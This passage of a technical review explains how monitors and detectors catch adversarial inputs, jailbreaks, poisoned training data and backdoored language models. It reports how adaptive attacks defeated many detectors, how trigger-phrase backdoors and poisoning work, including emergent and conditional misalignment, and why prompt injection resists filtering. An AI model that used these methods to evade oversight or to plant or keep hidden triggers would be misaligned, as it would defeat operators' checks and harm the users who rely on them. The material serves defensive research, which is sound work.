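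Comparing two classifiers on each prompt worked better than watching either one's scores over time. In a larger set of 100 attacked prompts, DeBERTa scored 49 as safe. An alarm that went off when DeBERTa's and Llama Guard's scores differed widely caught 37 of those 49, and one that compared DeBERTa with Text-Moderation caught 46. Random suffixes of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm in 6 of 49 cases. These results support the argument that spare components help detection, at least against attackers who don't know about them. However, Leong set the threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs would set off the alarm, which is far too many for a system that checks every prompt.

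Several of Leong's other results show that a monitor's performance depends heavily on its reference data. When harmless traffic included creative writing, code and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. An earlier version of the study reported that a betting test detected weak shifts better than the KS monitor. Leong withdrew that claim after finding that the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the KS monitor only 100. With the same 500 scores, the KS monitor had a shorter average delay, at 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

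Reference data also affect the betting test's guarantee, which assumes that the average normal score is known exactly. In simulations, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average and up to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores.

A sliding window discards old evidence, so it is poorly suited to detecting a low rate of unusual prompts. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of traffic was unusual. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when 4% was unusual, though it took about 930 prompts. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, since it barely changed in one run and reached 100% in another.

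The reweighting that WATCH relies on can also fail without warning. Leong used a similar method to adjust the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the weights separated old prompts from new ones so completely that every reference case received the same minimum weight, and the adjustment had almost no effect. Compressing the internal features to 32 numbers fixed this for Llama Guard on jailbreak prompts, raising the share of prediction sets that contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5%.

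Leong found another silent failure when using reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as safety judges. With a limit of 16 tokens, or word fragments, three older models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) used all of them on reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. Leong's software recorded the empty replies as "unsafe", which produced false alarms, but recording them as "safe" would have let every attack through.

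## Experiments on detecting adversarial inputs

As Leong found, a successful attack can make a classifier's own scores look normal, so detectors for images and other predictive tasks rely on other signs of an attack. Many detectors catch nearly every attack by attackers who don't know about them, but few have held up against adaptive attacks.

### What detectors look for

An adversarial change to an image is often finely tuned, so coarsening the image may undo it. The detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) runs the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, then compares the class probabilities. One copy has fewer colour levels, and another is smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median of the neighbouring pixels. Suppose a cargo scan gets 90% "clear" and 10% "prohibited", while its smoothed copy gets 20% and 80%. The probabilities differ by 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 out of a possible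 2, which would be enough to raise an alarm.

Detecting attacks by simplifying images works if the simplification undoes the attack and doesn't change the model's answers on normal images. Neither condition fully holds. On CIFAR-10, eleven attacks cut average accuracy on the attacked images to 2%, and smoothing over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels raised it to 77%. The same smoothing lowered accuracy on normal images from 94.8% to 89.3%. In images taken at a port, it might also erase a thin blade.

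Other detectors measure how far the classifier's internal activity is from normal, using methods such as the Mahalanobis distance or kernel density estimation. Kernel density estimation gives an image a high score if the activity it produces in the last hidden layer resembles that of many training images with the same label. These detectors rely on tampering making the activity unusual, but an attacker may be able to make a tampered scan of a rifle produce the same activity as an ordinary scan of machine parts.

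Batch detectors apply the two-sample tests used for drift, on the assumption that attacked images make up a large enough share of the batch.

An operator can also monitor each user's queries over time. An attacker without access to a model's internals often has to send hundreds of slightly different versions of one image. If the operator stores a short fingerprint of each recent query, an unusual run of near-copies can reveal the attack before any of the images fools the model. The method assumes that the attacker practises on the protected model, from one account, with images that resemble one another. Someone with twenty accounts could stay below the detection threshold, and a fixed camera that sends almost identical frames all day would cause false alarms. The method would be of little use at the port's own scanner, because an attacker could not send hundreds of versions of a container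 through it. It would suit a supplier that lets customers submit scans over the internet.

### Ten detectors and attackers who knew them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know about the detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its design but had to develop the attack on a copy trained on other data. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. None withstood the second attacker.

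The table gives results for five of the detectors. Distortion is the Euclidean distance between the original image and the attacked image, computed over all pixels.

| What the detector used | Test images | Strong attack, attacker unaware | Extra distortion an informed attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 10% |
| A second network reading the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 34% |
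| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | Detected (no rate given) | 86% |
| Disagreement when random parts of the network are off | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | About 400% |
| Blurring before classification | MNIST | 80% of attacks undone | None |

On CIFAR-10, even five times the distortion was invisible to people. On MNIST, the kernel density detector forced attackers to make changes that people could begin to notice. The same detector was useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of attacked images as more normal than the originals.

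The attacker who practised on a copy did almost as well as the fully informed one. Against the detector with the extra class, 98% of these attacks worked, the same share as against an unprotected classifier, with only 4% more distortion. Such an attacker sends no practice queries to the protected model, so a monitor designed to detect long runs of similar queries would find nothing.

One of the ten detectors relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are nearly always zero, and the usual attacks changed them. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector could not distinguish normal images from attacked ones. Test results on port scans with blank margins could mislead a buyer in the same way.

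Combining weak detectors did not help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied feature squeezing, which simplifies images to detect attacks, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on an equal mix of normal images and attacks made without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack beat each kind of simplification on every image tested. On CIFAR-10, reducing the colours raised the average distortion an attacker needed from 0.214 to 0.945, but smoothing did not raise it. The detector that combined them was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

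He et al. also combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately. Fooling all three required little more distortion than fooling the strongest one, possibly because the same adversarial image often worked against several defences. This weakens the case for using spare components to raise alarms, since Leong's comparison of two classifiers was tested only against attackers who had not tried to fool both.

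### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how existing techniques got around all thirteen defences the team had selected from three leading conferences. The designers' own attacks had often been too complicated or copied from work that broke an earlier defence.

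One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's raw scores move more than usual. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate. Standard attacks tend to produce images that lie unusually close to the boundary between two classes, or that the classifier labels with unusual confidence. The detector relied on these traits of particular attacks, and a different attack could avoid both.

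Another defence was so random that it misclassified the same unmodified MNIST digit 5–10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit an image until the defence made a mistake. With a 10% error rate, seven tries give a 52% chance of success (1 − 0.9⁷). A monitor on the user's queries would easily detect the repeated submissions, so combining the two methods could be useful.

The most resistant detectors in the study were built to be robust. Their designers trained one detector for each class and attacked the detectors during training. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to withstand attack. With a 5% false-alarm rate, its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Even 37% is lower than the accuracy that ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector.

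Tramèr and colleagues also noted that their attack on the noise-based detector would probably fail if the classifier were adversarially trained, because it is hard to alter an image so that a robust model gives it the same raw scores as an image from another class. They left that experiment to readers. It would be a more direct test of the claim that robustness helps detection than most published work.

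### How to test a detector

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack has to be designed after the defence has been completely specified. If the defence is changed in response to the attack, a new attack has to be designed. A port that adjusts its detector after a security test therefore needs another test.

The same paper recommends scoring each image by the most successful attack on it. Suppose attack A evades a detector on half of the images and attack B evades it on the other half. Testing each attack separately gives a detection rate of 50%. An attacker who can choose between them for each image always succeeds, so the true rate is 0%.

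A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector works. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that switches off random parts of the network, and it caught 60% of attacks in their first adaptive attempt. After they found out why that attempt had failed and redesigned it, 98% of attacks succeeded. Designers who stopped after the first attempt could have reported, in good faith, a 60% detection rate against an adaptive attack.

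Allowing very large changes to an image can reveal that an attack is too weak. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to half of the brightness range, the attacker can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. One of the thirteen defences had kept some of its accuracy in a test that allowed changes this large, which showed that the test was flawed, not that the defence was strong.

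Carlini and Wagner also asked designers to use more than one dataset, publish their code and report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Seven of the ten detectors they examined had no public code. A buyer could write these requests into a contract and include a budget for an outside team to attack the detector.

### USAD and harmless shifts

Carlini and Wagner had found batch tests especially weak. The MMD test saw nothing unusual in 100 attacked MNIST digits, or even in 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD mostly responds to a shift in the average, while attacks leave clearer traces elsewhere. In the classifier's internal features, attacked images may be more or less spread out than normal ones. They also tend to lie near a boundary between classes, where a little noise changes their features more. USAD has a statistic for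 each effect:

- Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread in the new batch and in the reference data.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) makes 200 noisy copies of every image, records how its features vary across them, and compares the pattern in the new batch with that in the reference data.

USAD combines the two and sets its threshold using random splits, as the MMD test does, usually for a 5% false-alarm rate. In tests on CIFAR-10 with PGD changes of up to 4 brightness levels, it detected all attacked batches of 10 images. An MMD test that also used internal features detected 29% of them.

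A drift monitor would raise an alarm for new scanners as readily as for an attack, so Zhou and colleagues checked how their PCD and VD statistics respond to harmless change. They used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, with batches of 50 images and reference sets of 100. At the usual threshold, PCD flagged 7.8% of the harmless batches and VD flagged 9.8%, while both detected every batch attacked with PGD. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of harmless batches caused an alarm, PCD still detected 99.57% of attacked batches and VD detected 99.93%.

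These results are good, but they cover only one mild shift and one standard attack, which was designed without regard to the detector. The researchers also used the shifted photographs to set the 1% threshold. To do the same, a port would need examples of each harmless change in advance, but it can't collect grainy scans before the new scanners arrive. Worn or blurry equipment could well change the spread of the features or their sensitivity to noise, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD may then raise an alarm.

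Separate experiments covered adaptive attacks. When PGD was also optimized to keep the statistics normal, USAD detected 81.8% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20. VD's detection rate fell most when VD was the target, from 100% to 18.6% with batches of 10. A stronger attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's method, reduced USAD's detection rate to 44.8% with batches of 50. A recent detector that examines images one by one caught none of the images produced by a matching attack on it. Batch testing therefore remained partly effective, but the near-perfect figures for harmless shifts do not apply to an attacker who knows about USAD.

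The other weakness is dilution, which occurs when only part of a batch is attacked. The next table shows how often USAD raised an alarm in such cases, with changes of up to 8 levels and 100 reference images.

| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the bottom row is little better than chance. Larger batches help less than one might hope because the reference set also limits the test. For n reference images and m new ones, the effective sample size is

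N = nm / (n + m)

With a reference set of n = 100, the effective sample size N is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. Zhou and colleagues show that when the share of attacked images halves, detection requires about four times the effective sample size. To detect smaller shares, a port would therefore have to enlarge its reference set as well as its batches.

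Grouping scans by shipper before testing them could help detect attacks as rare as 100 in a million scans. If one company sends 20 containers and tampers with 5, a quarter of its batch is adversarial. The reference data would then have to match that company's usual cargo, or the test might flag every shipper with unusual goods.

USAD offers some support for the idea that robust models make attacks easier to detect. VD detected 65% of PGD batches of 50 images with changes of 1 brightness level, and all of them with changes of 4 levels. A robust classifier that forces attackers to make larger changes could therefore make the batch test more sensitive. As with other detectors, the port would have to retest USAD after retraining the classifier. The port would also need access to the classifier's internal features, which a supplier may not provide.

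### AEGIS and single images

AEGIS, the detector by Boughdiri and colleagues, assesses each image separately. Its first stage sorts images into six categories, one for clean images and five for kinds of attack. The second stage makes 10 altered copies of the image and compares them using five measurements, such as how far the internal features move. A final classifier uses these measurements to assign a category and a level of uncertainty.

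The test used small photographs from 200 classes, with 10,000 clean images and 50,000 attacked ones. AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.961 for a simple one-step attack and 0.942 for PGD. The AUROC was lower for attacks that change the picture more visibly, at 0.910 for patches and 0.883 for geometric changes such as rotation. It was 0.865 for a combination of PGD and geometric changes that AEGIS had not been trained on.

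None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Boughdiri and colleagues also tried attacks designed on other classifiers, which AEGIS separated from clean images with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, but these weren't designed to evade it either. AEGIS relies on the same assumption as feature squeezing, that slight changes to an attacked image make the classifier's answers unstable. Adaptive attackers defeated feature squeezing within months, so there is little reason to trust AEGIS against them until someone has tested it. It is also unclear how the final classifier learned to identify five kinds of attack, since Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained it only on clean images.

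False alarms would be a problem even if attackers didn't know about the detector. The first stage caught 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean ones. In the network of ports with 100 attacks among a million daily scans, it would catch about 90 attacks a day but raise about 38,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 420 would be real. AEGIS also has to run the classifier 11 times for each image, and its designers have not yet measured its speed.

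### Guarantees against patches

A certified detector comes with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind, including adaptive ones. Suppose the port wants protection against any patch of up to 10 by 10 pixels, with any pattern, anywhere in a scan of 100 by 100 pixels. It could use this procedure:

1. Cover part of the scan with a blank square of 19 by 19 pixels and classify the result. Repeat this for 100 positions of the square, chosen so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them.
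2. If all 100 answers agree, accept that answer. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

If an attacker adds a patch to a scan of a rifle for which all 100 answers would otherwise be "prohibited", at least one square hides the patch completely. For that square, the classifier receives the same covered image as it would without the patch, so its answer is still "prohibited". Since the 100 answers cannot all be "clear", the attacker can cause an alarm but cannot get the scan accepted as "clear", even with full knowledge of the system.

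The guarantee does not cover two patches, a larger patch or faint changes spread across the whole scan, which need certified detectors like those in Tramèr's comparison.

The proof also applies only to scans that pass the test when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose the classifier normally labels 95% of scans correctly, but on 15% of all scans one of the squares hides something decisive and changes the answer. The system would then accept only 80% of scans with the correct label and raise false alarms on those 15%. The port could reduce the false alarms by ignoring disagreements in which the classifier has little confidence, but the proof would then cover fewer scans. Every scan would also need 100 runs of the classifier.

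This kind of certification is better suited to road signs that fill most of an image than to small objects, such as a pistol in a container. If a pistol fits under the blank square, the classifier will output "clear" when the square covers it, so the scan has no guarantee. An attacker could put the patch right beside the pistol, where the same square hides both.

### Attacks on physical objects

Most of these experiments altered image files. A smuggler has to alter the cargo instead, without controlling the scanner's angle or the noise and compression in the resulting image. These obstacles give less protection than one might expect. He et al. cite earlier research in which photographs of adversarial images still fooled a classifier.

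An attacker can also design changes to an image to survive resizing, compression and screenshots. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) tested such changes, limited to a strip covering 22% of the image's height, on classifiers that distinguish AI-made images from real photographs. The AUROC of one classifier fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and the share of AI-made images that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a second analysis of the same classifier and type of attack gave an AUROC of 0.938 and a share of 36%. When one fixed pattern was added to many different images, 35% of them passed as real. A smuggler might similarly reuse one arrangement of metal sheets in many containers.

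Budhkar and colleagues simulated the processing in software and did not print anything. Boughdiri and colleagues did not test printed patches either, so the AUROC of 0.910 for patches may not hold for stickers on real objects.

### When a partial detector is worth having

Defenders of imperfect detectors reply that a detector can be useful without stopping every attack if it makes attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner's results partly support this, since several detectors forced attackers to distort images more. But extra distortion matters only if it pushes the attack past some limit. At the port, a visible change to a scan is an obstacle if an inspector looks at it, but it matters little if the classifier clears most containers without human review.

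The consequences of a failed attempt matter more. Suppose a detector catches 45% of adaptive attacks, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can retry without penalty, such as someone uploading images to a website, needs about two attempts on average to get one through. A smuggler can't retry so easily, because being caught means losing the container and possibly going to prison. The probability of getting ten containers through in a row would be 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because a method that evades the detector once will probably evade it again.

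Keeping the detector secret makes attacks only slightly harder. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, attackers who had practised on a copy of the detector succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% if they accepted 28% more distortion. Detectors that catch only some attacks are more useful against attackers who put in less effort, like the phishers in NIST's example.

An adaptive attack also takes much less work to reuse than to design. Tramèr and colleagues published the code for their thirteen attacks so that others could check the results. If a supplier sells the same detector to 200 ports, an attacker who learns to evade it at one can try the same method at the other 199.

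## Experiments on finding poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not need to evade a detector. Suppose 250 of the scans in the port's archive contain the metal-tape cross used as the trigger in the earlier example. The port would probably take its reference data from the same archive, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar scans would find close matches for a container with the cross. A drift monitor would also detect no change, because the classifier has cleared these containers since it was first used.

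Ordinary tests miss the problem too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a language model that answers questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, the model agrees with the user whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on all other prompts stays at about 88%. A tester would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Test scores can even favour the poisoned model, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies models of program code, warns that existing attacks could lead developers to prefer it.

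Further training on good data can hide bad behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), experimenters trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which it did almost perfectly on the standard test. With a system prompt about coding, however, it still misbehaved substantially on two of the test's eight questions, so a reminder of the earlier training worked like a backdoor trigger even though nobody had planted one.

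### Spectral signatures

A backdoor that doesn't show in a model's answers may show in its internal activity. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network will learn to respond strongly to a trigger, because the trigger is the only thing in a mislabelled image that predicts its label. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
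2. For all training images with one label, record the internal representation r, a list of numbers from one of the network's late layers.
3. Subtract the average representation r̄ for that label from each.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the outlier score ((r − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the user expects.
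7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch.

The direction of greatest variance, v, tends to point towards the poisoned images. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, σ² the largest variance within either the clean or the poisoned group in any direction, and Δ the distance between the two groups' averages. Mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the averages. If ε is 10% and Δ is 8σ, this adds 0.09 × 64σ² ≈ 5.8σ², several times the variance within either group. The direction v therefore lies close to that line, and the poisoned images lie far out along it.

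Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small coloured mark and the wrong label. The poisoned networks classified 92–93% of normal test images correctly, the same as a clean network, but most of them gave the attacker's label to about 90% or more of the marked images. The poison was easy to see inside the network. Adding marked cars to the cat images raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. After the suspected images were removed and the network was retrained, it gave the attacker's label to marked images about as often as a network trained only on clean data.

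The procedure removes the same number of images from every class, whether or not the class is poisoned. A user who allows for 500 poisoned images discards 750 from each of the ten classes. This may clean the dataset without showing that an attack took place, so an operator who wants to detect attacks also has to examine the scores.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

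Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

When 10% of a class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart to meet this condition, and at 1% they have to be 24.5σ apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but poison is harder to find when it is rare or when the network has only partly learned it. In one test, 250 marked plane images produced a backdoor that worked 74% of the time, and 57 of them remained after the removal step. When a backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, usually none remained.

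An attacker can also make poisoned images whose representations resemble those of normal ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of about 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The experimenters made detection easier by identifying the class that contained the poison, and the method selected 135 images from it. In most cases, none of the selected images were poisoned, although a random selection would have included about 15 poisoned images.

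### The 250-document study

Language models learn from more text than anyone can read, and much of it comes from websites that strangers can edit. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much of that text an attacker would need to control (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

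The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. These models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to whether the attack worked.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

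420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model it was 0.0035%.

If every document had the same length, the largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance they would have to read about 1.8 million, or 1.2% of the dataset. That percentage is the same for a dataset of any size, because it depends only on the number of poisoned documents:

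1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The amount of reading therefore grows in step with the dataset, while the attacker's work stays the same.

Software could check every document, but it would face the base-rate problem. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 155,000 false alarms. However, a single confirmed example may reveal the trigger, and a text search for that trigger could then find the other 249.

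The study has not shown that an attacker could do serious damage to a finished product this way. Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training developers carry out before release. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued. However, when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

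### Poison that works only when mixed with clean data

Adding clean data can also make a poisoning attack more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

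They found the same pattern in other experiments. For each one, the table shows how often the model produced the backdoor behavior when the trigger was present.

| Behaviour | Trained on poison only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
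| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they have a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The digit classifier is the most similar to the port's classifier. Its poison consisted of 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a patch and the label 7, alongside correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 clean, ordinary digits from 0 to 4 strengthened the backdoor. Adding 9,000 more of the other digits instead reduced the rate to 6.2%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the effect. Longer training doesn't explain the German result either, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

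Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data help the model work out what the behaviour goes with. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can attribute the German to either, and training favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without any German, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

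L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the added data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

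A port could therefore miss a backdoor if it audited a new broker by training a trial classifier on that broker's scans alone, because the backdoor might form only once the port mixed the scans with its archive. The port would have to test a classifier trained on the full mixture, with the trigger present. The evidence so far comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, with poison that the experimenters made themselves. One of the language models learned to answer in German even without clean data when it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried. Removing marks that identify a source, such as a broker's stamp, might therefore prevent some backdoors even if nobody finds the bad examples, but they have not tested this as a general defence.

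Training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in an October 2026 study, which Infobae covered in *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026).

### Searching a finished model for triggers

A buyer often gets the model without the training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner for this situation. It uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that the backdoored models they studied reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

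1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes memorised training examples.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and score it on three signs of a trigger. The model should process the piece almost separately from the question, its output should become less random, and its answers should differ from the usual ones.
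4. Take the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code after the trigger. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger also activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. The scanner missed the other five fixed-sentence models mainly because the trigger didn't stand out in the leaked text or didn't reach the top ten.

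None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Scanning thousands of models from a public library would require a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate. The last step also requires a measure that suits the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would require a third.

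An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a topic as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Comparing the internal activity of two models made that text stand out, but the text revealed only the topic, not the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from knowing what the backdoor did and tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

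Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) summarises the company's own scanner and recommends using it as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries to a supplier's server cannot run it. Even with the files, no scanner can find every backdoor if the cryptographic proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues applies.

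Operators can also watch for triggers while a model is in use. One way is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which such probes recognised triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. However, researchers had built the models to misbehave as test cases, and attackers may hide backdoors better.

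Internal signals sometimes appear before bad behaviour does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an internal feature linked to misalignment became active when 5% of the training examples were incorrect, while tests of the model's answers still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once the incorrect share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. However, finding a signal does not necessarily provide a way to correct the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but those features did not always control what the model did.

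### Provenance records, hashes and saved versions

Some design measures work even if nobody recognises a bad training example. Suppose the port retrains its classifier every month and keeps every version. In September, an inspector opens a container that the classifier had cleared and finds rifles behind a cross of metal tape. The port runs the scan through each saved version and finds that those up to February flag the container, while the later ones clear it. The backdoor probably came with the March data. The port can restore the February version the same day, although that version has not adapted to anything that changed since. If every version clears the scan, the port has no safe version to restore.

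Saved versions of a model may also reveal tampering before an incident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its internal activity, and they could identify the subject from those traces. An analyst needs the model from before the training to compare with the trained one. A few poisoned scans in a month of varied cargo scans might leave a much fainter trace.

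A provenance record lists where each training example came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. The port could use one to trace the March scans to three brokers, then retrain without each broker's scans in turn and see when the cross stops triggering the backdoor. The results of Clarke and colleagues suggest some caution, because removing an honest broker's clean scans might also make the backdoor disappear, and the port would then blame the wrong supplier. Even an accurate record of a scan's origin doesn't show that its label is correct.

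If the port trains its models in a separate environment, with no internet connection and only a few authorised users, outsiders have fewer ways to alter the data or the model. The port can use access logs to see who copied files in or changed the training code. The separation does not protect against poisoned data that the port has approved.

The port could also calculate a cryptographic hash of every scan and label on arrival and check the hashes before each retraining. If an intruder changed a label from "prohibited" to "clear", its hash would no longer match, and the port would know which file to examine before retraining the classifier. The port should keep the hashes on another system, where the intruder can't rewrite them. As with the model hashes that ETSI requires, a match doesn't reveal poison that was in the files when they arrived. But this check hardly suffers from the base-rate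 problem, because an unchanged file always produces the same hash. Its false alarms come from legitimate changes, such as an inspector correcting a label, and the port can avoid most of them by recording each correction with a new hash.

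## Experiments on protecting language-model systems by filtering and by architecture

A port can use hashes to check its training scans, because it knows what each file should contain, but not the manifests its assistant reads, because shippers write new ones every day and any of them may contain an injected instruction. Some developers train classifiers to recognise and block these attacks. Others design the system so that text from strangers can't trigger a harmful action, even if the attack isn't detected.

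### Why prompt injection is hard to filter

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls mixing instructions and data in one stream of text the "original sin" of language models in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the text and ignore them in another.

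A related problem is that a filter has only the text to examine. An adversarial image often carries traces of the calculation that produced it, but an injection can be plain English. An honest shipper might write "Release on arrival, as agreed with the port office", and the sentence becomes an attack because of who wrote it and what the assistant does next.

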